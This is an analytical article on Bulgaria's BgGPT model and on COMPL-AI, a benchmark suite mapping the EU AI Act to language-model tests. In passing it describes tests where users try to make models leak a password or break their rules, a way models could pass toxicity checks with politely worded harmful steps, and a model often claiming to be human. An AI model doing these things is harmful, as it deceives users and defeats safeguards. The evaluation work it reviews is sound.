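The test has 35 tasks, seven from each year from 2022 to 2026. Thirty are multiple choice, and five ask for four short answers each. Marinov left out the task that asks for a short interpretive text because marking it would have needed more personal judgement. He removed the year and other identifying details, switched off the services' memory and gave each year's tasks to each service three times, always in a new session, for a total of 60 sessions. He used the free versions available on 4 July 2026.

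| Free chat service | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 88.1% |
| ChatGPT | 86.0% |
| BgGPT | 68.8% |
| Claude | 61.4% |

Every task had equal weight, so BgGPT earned about 72 of a possible 105 points over the three runs, and Gemini about 92. All four services did worse on the short-answer tasks than on the multiple-choice tasks.

Thirty-five tasks is a small sample, and repeating them three times doesn't add new ones. Assuming the tasks are independent, the standard error of BgGPT's score is at most about 8 percentage points. The gap between BgGPT and Gemini is then roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but BgGPT's lead over Claude could easily be.

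This is the most useful evidence available for a pupil or teacher choosing a free service to help with Bulgarian literature, and it favours Gemini or ChatGPT. It can't show that training on Bulgarian text was useless, because the services also differ in model size, base model and much else. Comparing BgGPT with the Gemma model it came from would isolate the effect of that training. Marinov also notes the technical differences, and warns that the exams, which are public, may have been in any of the models' training data.

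INSAIT announced an update to its chat a few days later. According to INSAIT's *BgGPT Introduces New Performance and Transparency Improvements*, the update brought faster answers to simple tasks, clearer status messages and, in some cases, cited sources. These changes would not obviously raise a literature score.

### The Academy of Sciences study

In the dispute of late 2026, critics used a study by the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences against BgGPT. In its 5 December reply in Mediapool, INSAIT objected that the study has "gaps" and that others have used it to discredit Bulgarian AI. The summary of the reply does not identify the study or list the gaps.

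The most likely candidate is MMLU-BG, though this is an inference. Ten researchers, most of them linguists at the Academy, presented the benchmark in May 2026. *Bulgarian Massive Multitask Language Understanding Benchmark* (Koeva, Stoyanova et al., 2026) describes 14,093 questions in 56 subjects, from science to the humanities and professional skills. Specialists in Bulgarian translated the English original by hand, using textbooks and terminology dictionaries, and a second expert checked every subject. INSAIT's own version of MMLU, by contrast, began as a machine translation.

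The researchers gave seven language models the English and Bulgarian questions, with one worked example in each prompt, and counted correct answers. They also compared their translation with a machine translation. Koeva and colleagues conclude that the benchmark shows strengths and weaknesses in different subjects, and that tasks involving cultural context or linguistic nuance are more sensitive to translation than scientific ones. They add that smaller models, which people often use for languages with less text, still score far below the maximum. None of these conclusions is specific to BgGPT.

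If this is the study, INSAIT would have some reasonable objections. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to a model's answers, and gave the model one example where INSAIT gives five. MMLU-BG is also a translation of an American test, so it barely tests knowledge of Bulgaria, and Marinov points out that it has no separate set of questions on literature. But a modest result for BgGPT would hardly be surprising, since in INSAIT's own 2024 test the 27-billion-parameter model only equalled Gemma on MMLU and scored nine points below Qwen.

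The Academy has since presented a second test, which covers reading and reasoning. Valentina Stefanova (2026) described its 232 popular-science and informative texts, each with ten questions, in *Набори от данни на български език за оценка на големи езикови модели*. A language model drafted the questions and answers, and people corrected them.

### Mockery in 2024

INSAIT opened the first BgGPT chat to the public on 3 March 2024, Bulgaria's national holiday. Many people mocked it. Economic.bg's *Colossal misunderstanding* summarised complaints that the chatbot made things up, fell for simple tricks and denied knowing its creators or its Bulgarian roots. Critics called it a "blunder" and a "disaster", and criticised the state for spending millions on it.

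INSAIT replied that people had misunderstood the project. BgGPT was meant as a component that companies and public bodies could use to build their own tools, and the public chatbot was only one use of it. INSAIT had planned for such uses since at least January, before the chat opened, when it wrote about applications for education, business, health care and public administration and promised an event to teach Bulgarian developers how to train the model further.

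Still, it seems fair to judge BgGPT as a chatbot. INSAIT could expect people to compare it with ChatGPT when it chose the name and opened the model to everyone on the national holiday. The chat has also become more central since then. At the launch of version 3.0, BNR reported, Vechev called the new site "a national platform for artificial intelligence" for all citizens and institutions. The site now accepts images, voice and documents and can search the internet.

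The BgGPT models have improved a lot. An early version with 7 billion parameters averaged 54.36 on INSAIT's Bulgarian benchmarks, ten points lower than the 27-billion-parameter model released later that year.

### Who uses it

The National Revenue Agency, Bulgaria's tax office, is the largest known user. Its staff use a system built by INSAIT to search tax and social security law, internal documents and official sources, and to draft answers to questions from citizens and businesses. After a pilot, the agency extended the system to its head office and seven regional directorates. INSAIT's goal for the next stage is daily use by more than 7,000 employees. The institute says the system is competitive with paid products on the agency's tasks, but has published no figures to support this.

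The other main area is public procurement, where INSAIT built an assistant called ODIS for the National Audit Office. According to Sofia University, ODIS takes public data from the state's electronic procurement platform, and BgGPT extracts and summarises the information auditors need to check whether a tender was lawful. In *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits*, the office calls ODIS a pilot. In May 2026 its president, Dimitar Glavchev, still described the first module in the future tense, and in November INSAIT announced that auditors would start using its AI in procurement audits in 2027.

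The government also plans to use BgGPT in the system that manages EU funds, which has automated some procurement checks since 2022. Officials expect procedural checks to take nearly 80% less time, according to Economic.bg's *BgGPT will assist in the evaluation of public procurement*. A fair test of that forecast would also count the errors that the faster checks miss.

Burgas was the first municipality to adopt BgGPT. According to INSAIT, the city's pilot summarises the municipal council's decisions for residents and sorts them by topic and session. More state work is likely. On 3 December 2026, during the dispute, Cross.bg reported that the innovation minister, Ivan Vasilev, wanted INSAIT in the national programme for AI in public administration.

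There is less evidence of use by companies. The energy company EVN has built BgGPT into its new voice assistant, so the headline of Dobroslav Dimitrov's interview with Mediapool, which alleged "zero effect" for Bulgarian business, is too strong. But one named customer doesn't show a large effect, and companies can use a free model without telling anyone.

Teachers' experience is also hard to measure. In *Multilingualism and AI*, Tsvetkova and Stoicheva interviewed ten educators and researchers, who compared BgGPT with other tools, mainly ChatGPT. They generally found generative AI helpful for saving time, translating and learning languages. They worried about inaccuracies, shallow learning and the dominance of English-language content, and a Bulgarian model might ease that last concern. Ten interviews are too few to show how many teachers use BgGPT or whether pupils learn more with it.

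INSAIT's broadest figure is more than 450,000 downloads. This can overstate the number of users, because one developer may download several versions and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. It can also understate it, because the tax agency could serve thousands of employees from a single copy, and people who use the chat on the website download nothing. INSAIT counted more than 2 million questions in the chat between March 2024 and the launch of the 27-billion-parameter version later that year. The number of people who return each month would be a better measure of use than either figure.

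### Does Bulgaria need its own model?

Vechev's main argument, which he made in an interview with azbuki.bg, is that control over AI reduces dependence on foreign technology and guarantees security and sovereignty. The tax agency, for example, can run BgGPT on its own machines and keep taxpayers' data off an American company's servers.

But the agency could get the same privacy by running any open-weight model, such as plain Gemma or Qwen, on the same machines. Data protection is therefore a reason to choose open weights and only indirectly a reason to pay for Bulgarian training. The sovereignty BgGPT offers is also limited, because it starts from Google's model and carries Google's licence terms, and INSAIT thanks Google for the cloud credits that paid for training. Bulgaria can keep using the models it has already downloaded, but a better BgGPT depends on Google, or someone else, releasing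 a better base model.

Small models are cheaper to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter BgGPT needs about 54 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, which fits on one data-centre graphics card, while Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model needs about 470. If BgGPT is as good as Qwen's model in Bulgarian, an office with steady demand could save a lot on hardware by using it. Someone who asks a few questions a week can use a free chat service without buying any hardware.

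Language and local knowledge are the only advantages that come from the Bulgarian training itself. INSAIT's comparisons with Gemma suggest that these advantages are real but moderate, and each new general model reduces them. Marinov's result is the strongest evidence against them, because Bulgarian literature is where a national model ought to do well. Marinov also cites CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, on which strong general models sometimes beat models trained for a particular country.

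The case for using BgGPT is therefore much stronger for the tax agency than for a 7th-grader. The agency needs a model it can run privately, and BgGPT did best in Bulgarian among the open-weight models INSAIT tested. Before the state extends BgGPT to more offices, it would be worth having someone other than INSAIT compare it with the newest open-weight models on real tax questions and tenders. The trial would cost little compared with the funding the state has already given INSAIT.

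## COMPL-AI, which turns the EU AI Act into tests of language models

INSAIT also helps to test other organisations' models through COMPL-AI, a free set of benchmarks, each tied to a part of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act requires AI systems to have properties such as robustness, but it doesn't specify how to measure them. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without giving a number. Laws often use such words on purpose, to leave room for judges, but engineers need more specific criteria to test a model.

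### What the Act requires, and when

The Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict technical requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), ensure cybersecurity and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the European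 Commission designates it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, INSAIT's own training of the 27-billion-parameter BgGPT took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, well under 1% of the threshold.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some recent papers still give that date. On 7 May 2026, the EU's institutions reached a provisional deal to amend the Act, according to *Who judges the judges?* (2026). *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) notes that the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July with new deadlines and some new prohibitions.

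A code of practice and harmonised standards are meant to fill in the Act's technical detail. The code, which covers general-purpose models, has been final since July 2025. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and once they are officially cited, anyone who follows them is presumed to meet the law. These standards were still to come when Paul and Nandy (2026) described their own way of automating the Act's checks in *Governance-as-Code*, shortly before the original August deadline.

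### Who made it

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI on 16 October 2024. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) described the method and the first results. Seven of the paper's twelve authors list ETH as an affiliation, three list LatticeFlow and three list INSAIT, including Martin Vechev, who lists both ETH and INSAIT. Five of the six lead authors are at ETH and the sixth is at LatticeFlow. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* also credits the method to ETH's researchers, so INSAIT seems to have been a junior partner in the original research.

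LatticeFlow AI spun out of ETH, according to Data Phoenix, and sells tools for AI safety and compliance. Petar Tsankov, who co-wrote the paper, is the company's chief executive and co-founder, so he has a commercial interest in the framework's success. Neither the paper nor the launch release mentions whether Vechev has a stake in the company. Given the dispute over firms linked to INSAIT, it would be better to disclose this either way.

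### From articles to tests

The team collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk into one list. They tagged each requirement so that users can pick the ones that apply to them. Then they sorted the list under six principles from the Act's introduction:

- human oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and the handling of data
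- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the absence of discrimination
- the good of society and the environment

COMPL-AI derives eighteen technical requirements from the Act, each a property of a model that a test could in principle measure. Twelve have benchmarks. Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's output) and explainability have none, because researchers have no agreed way to measure them. Two more, the model's general description and its environmental impact, are covered by forms that providers fill in. The last two are summaries of risks and of evaluations, which reuse the other results. The principle of human oversight has no technical requirement, because it concerns how people use a system.

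In 2024 the team could score only eleven of the twelve. It could not score the suitability of the training data, because that requires access to data the providers had not released.

### Robustness, from Article 15 to a score

The robustness requirement is based on Article 15(1), quoted above, and on Article 55(1)(a), which requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. COMPL-AI uses five tests, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The scores below are for Mistral-7B Instruct, which is in the same family as the base model of the first BgGPT.

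1. **Changed wording: 0.98.** The team altered 500 general knowledge questions in ten ways, such as typos, dialect and synonyms. The score is the accuracy on the altered questions divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1.
2. **Reversed questions: 0.283.** The model sees a text, a yes-or-no question and its answer. It then has to answer a slightly different question with the opposite answer.
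3. **Reversed reviews: 0.12.** This works in a similar way, with film reviews that a small edit has turned from positive to negative or the other way round.
4. **Forecasts: 0.58.** The model predicts a quantity that can't fall, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, for five future dates. If ρ is the rank correlation between the dates and the forecasts, the score is (1 + ρ)/2.
5. **Self-consistency: 0.70.** The model describes a topic and then rewrites each sentence from its key facts. ChatGPT looks for contradictions between the two versions.

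The score for robustness is the plain average:

(0.98 + 0.283 + 0.12 + 0.58 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.53

Typos hardly affected the model, but it usually missed small changes that reversed a review's meaning, a serious failure that the average obscures. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 0.50, so a score of 0.12 suggests that the model was mostly repeating the verdict on the first review.

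Robustness then goes into an average with resistance to cyberattacks, where Mistral-7B scored 0.27. That gives 0.40 for the principle of technical robustness and safety. The last step averages the five principles that have scores:

(0.40 + 0.99 + 0.61 + 0.64 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.72

Guldimann and colleagues use plain averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but they average in stages, which gives the requirements different weights. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it makes up 20% of the overall score, compared with 10% for robustness and 5% for disclosing that the user is talking to an AI. The researchers also published a second overall score, which averages the eleven requirements directly. Mistral-7B gets 0.68 on that score, and Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B swap places.

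### The twelve models of 2024

The first evaluation covered nine open-weight models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-72B. It also covered three closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. All are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 0.84, while Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B shared the lowest, 0.72.

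| Requirement | Main basis in the Act | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Articles 15, 55 | 0.53 (Mistral-7B) | 0.90 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Cyberattack resilience | Articles 15, 55 | 0.27 (Mistral-7B) | 0.80 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| No copyright infringement | Article 53 | 0.98 (Mixtral-8x7B) | 1.00 (two models) |
| Privacy | Article 2 | 1.00 (all) | 1.00 (all) |
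| Capabilities and limitations | Articles 13, 53 | 0.48 (Llama 2-7B) | 0.91 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Interpretability | Articles 13, 14 | 0.61 (Qwen1.5-72B) | 0.98 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Disclosure of AI | Article 50 | 0.36 (Yi-34B) | 1.00 (three models) |
| Traceability (watermarks) | Article 50 | 0 (all) | 0 (all) |
| Absence of bias | Articles 10, 15 | 0.65 (Llama 2-7B) | 0.86 (two models) |
| Fairness | Article 10, Annex IV | 0.37 (Qwen1.5-72B) | 0.63 (Llama 2-70B) |
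| Harmful content | Recitals 75, 110 | 0.96 (two models) | 0.99 (Claude 3 Opus) |

The models were clearly weak on security, with six of the twelve scoring below 0.50 on tests in which a user tries to make the model leak a password or break its rules. The smaller and older models also did worst on robustness. High capability did not guarantee good results in other areas. Qwen1.5-72B had the second-best capability score of the open-weight models, after Llama 3-70B, but came last in fairness and interpretability. Yi-34B gave the wrong answer to about 47 of 74 questions about whether it was human.

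Some of these scores can be misleading. Claude 3 Opus appears well behind GPT-4 Turbo in robustness, with a score of 0.81 against 0.90, but the team could run only two of the five tests on Claude. On those two, the averages are almost equal, at 0.815 for Claude and 0.825 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Fairness had the lowest scores of any requirement apart from watermarking, but its two tests are hard to interpret. In one, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, and it loses points if the list changes when the user's description mentions an attribute such as age or religion. Recommending different films to a teenager and a pensioner would lower the score, though few people would call that discrimination. In the other, the model guesses who has a high income, and the score depends on whether it treats men and women alike. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B both got a perfect 1.00, but a model could get that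 score by giving everyone the same answer, because accuracy doesn't count.

The high scores on the harmful content tests are also less reassuring than they look. One test gives the model plainly harmful instructions, such as a request for steps to steal someone's identity, and then runs a toxicity detector on the reply, so a model could pass by giving useful steps in polite language.

### DeepSeek and the second version

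In February 2025 the partners published results for two small "distilled" models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained existing Llama and Qwen models to imitate its larger one. According to INSAIT, the distilled models ranked last in cybersecurity among all the models tested and below average on bias, and did worse on both than the original Llama and Qwen models. They were better than the originals at avoiding toxic text. INSAIT calls this a joint study, while LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* credits the evaluation to LatticeFlow AI. The results don't apply to DeepSeek's full-size model, which has different parameters.

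The team has since rebuilt the suite. The second version, described in the *COMPL-AI* code repository from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and has a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Models now often write out full answers, whereas the first version used the probabilities they gave to each option. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

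The new version replaces some old tests with harder ones, because benchmarks become less useful once models get nearly everything right or have seen the questions in training. For coding, it drops HumanEval's 164 short problems and adds SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects. It also adds tests of honesty and factual accuracy.

Coverage of the Act has narrowed in other areas, at least for now. The list no longer has tests for copyright, privacy, watermarks or training data. Nine of the 27 listed benchmarks measure capabilities, up from five in the first version, although the 2024 paper criticised developers for concentrating on capabilities. The maintainers describe the update as unfinished. They plan to widen the coverage and add the code of practice's chapter on safety and security.

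The best-documented user is the French bank BNP Paribas, whose staff based a dashboard called VERA on COMPL-AI's list of requirements. ETH's researchers gave their 2024 results to the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models.

### Do the scores show compliance?

Guldimann and colleagues write that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. They set no pass marks, and they can't turn a score into a statement about compliance until official standards exist. For example, nobody can yet tell whether a robustness score of 0.53 is "appropriate".

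The same paper does conclude that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act. That conclusion is based mainly on how little the providers had disclosed about the models' training, which anyone can check without a benchmark. Later publicity was less precise: INSAIT's headline announced "EU AI regulatory flaws in DeepSeek", although the tests had found low scores on security and bias.

A perfect score on COMPL-AI's privacy and copyright tests can mean very little. The privacy test gives a model someone's name and checks whether it completes the sentence with that person's email address. The copyright test gives it the opening of a passage from a book and checks whether it continues the passage almost word for word. Guldimann and colleagues didn't have the training data, so they had to guess which people and books to try, and a model could have memorised thousands of other books and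 still score 1.00. Nearly every model got full marks, and the researchers themselves call these benchmarks largely ineffective.

The zero for watermarks is uninformative for a different reason. The test requires providers to offer a service that detects their watermark, and none did. The researchers gave open-weight models a zero automatically, because current watermarks depend on software around the model that users can leave out.

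LatticeFlow's marketing makes the framework sound more official than it is. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* describes it as "Welcomed by the EU AI Office". But the launch release from INSAIT (2024) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, who welcomed the study and platform "as a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". The Commission did not approve the mapping or agree to accept the scores as evidence, and *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* rightly calls the framework unofficial.

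A newer approach tests how models behave in situations where the law applies. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the non-profit Aithos tested twelve models in ten scenarios based on the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and that all of them failed core checks. These scenarios test compliance more directly than a trivia benchmark does, but the results still depend on how Aithos interprets the law.

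### VERA and Governance-as-Code

VERA is for people who have to approve an AI system but don't write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) also counts twelve of the eighteen requirements as measurable, and adds a measurement of the energy each test run uses. Staff can click on a score in the dashboard to see the tests and answers behind it. In a study, ten participants answered 70% of questions about a set of results correctly with the dashboard and 45% with the raw files. However, nine of the ten were AI researchers, and everyone used the dashboard second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

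VERA also does what COMPL-AI avoids: it sorts scores into coloured bands, with limits at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues call these limits policy choices and don't claim that they come from the Act. The main gauge combines four requirements:

100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness)

For Mistral 7B this gives:

100 × (0.35 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.596 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000) = 67.0

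That was the highest result of the four models tested, and all four were in the orange band. But more than half of Mistral's points came from privacy and robustness, on which every model scored the same. The privacy score came from a scan of sample documents and did not depend on the model, and the robustness score came from a simplified substitute test. With equal weights for the four requirements, three of the models would have moved up to the green band.

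In COMPL-AI's 2024 results, Mistral-7B came last in both robustness and cyberattack resilience. The two teams used different tests and perhaps different releases of the model, so their tools could give completely different results even with the same list of requirements.

Governance-as-Code checks a whole system each time a company changes it, while COMPL-AI tests a model on its own. Paul and Nandy turn Articles 8 to 15 into 43 pass-or-fail rules that run automatically before release and during use. In one of their two case studies, a company's advice chatbot drew on a collection of documents that staff rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, its rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so its COMPL-AI score would have stayed the same. The rules found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of work where the audit took 72.

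For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate a pass mark:

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop from that rate that the company will accept. With a baseline of 95%, a tolerance of 5 points and a floor of 85%, the system has to pass 90% of the tests. The company must record all three numbers with its reasons, so an auditor can challenge them. This is more useful to a regulator than an average with no pass mark. But a provider that claims a lower pass rate gets an easier target, down to the floor. Until harmonised standards set that floor, the company under inspection has to choose it.
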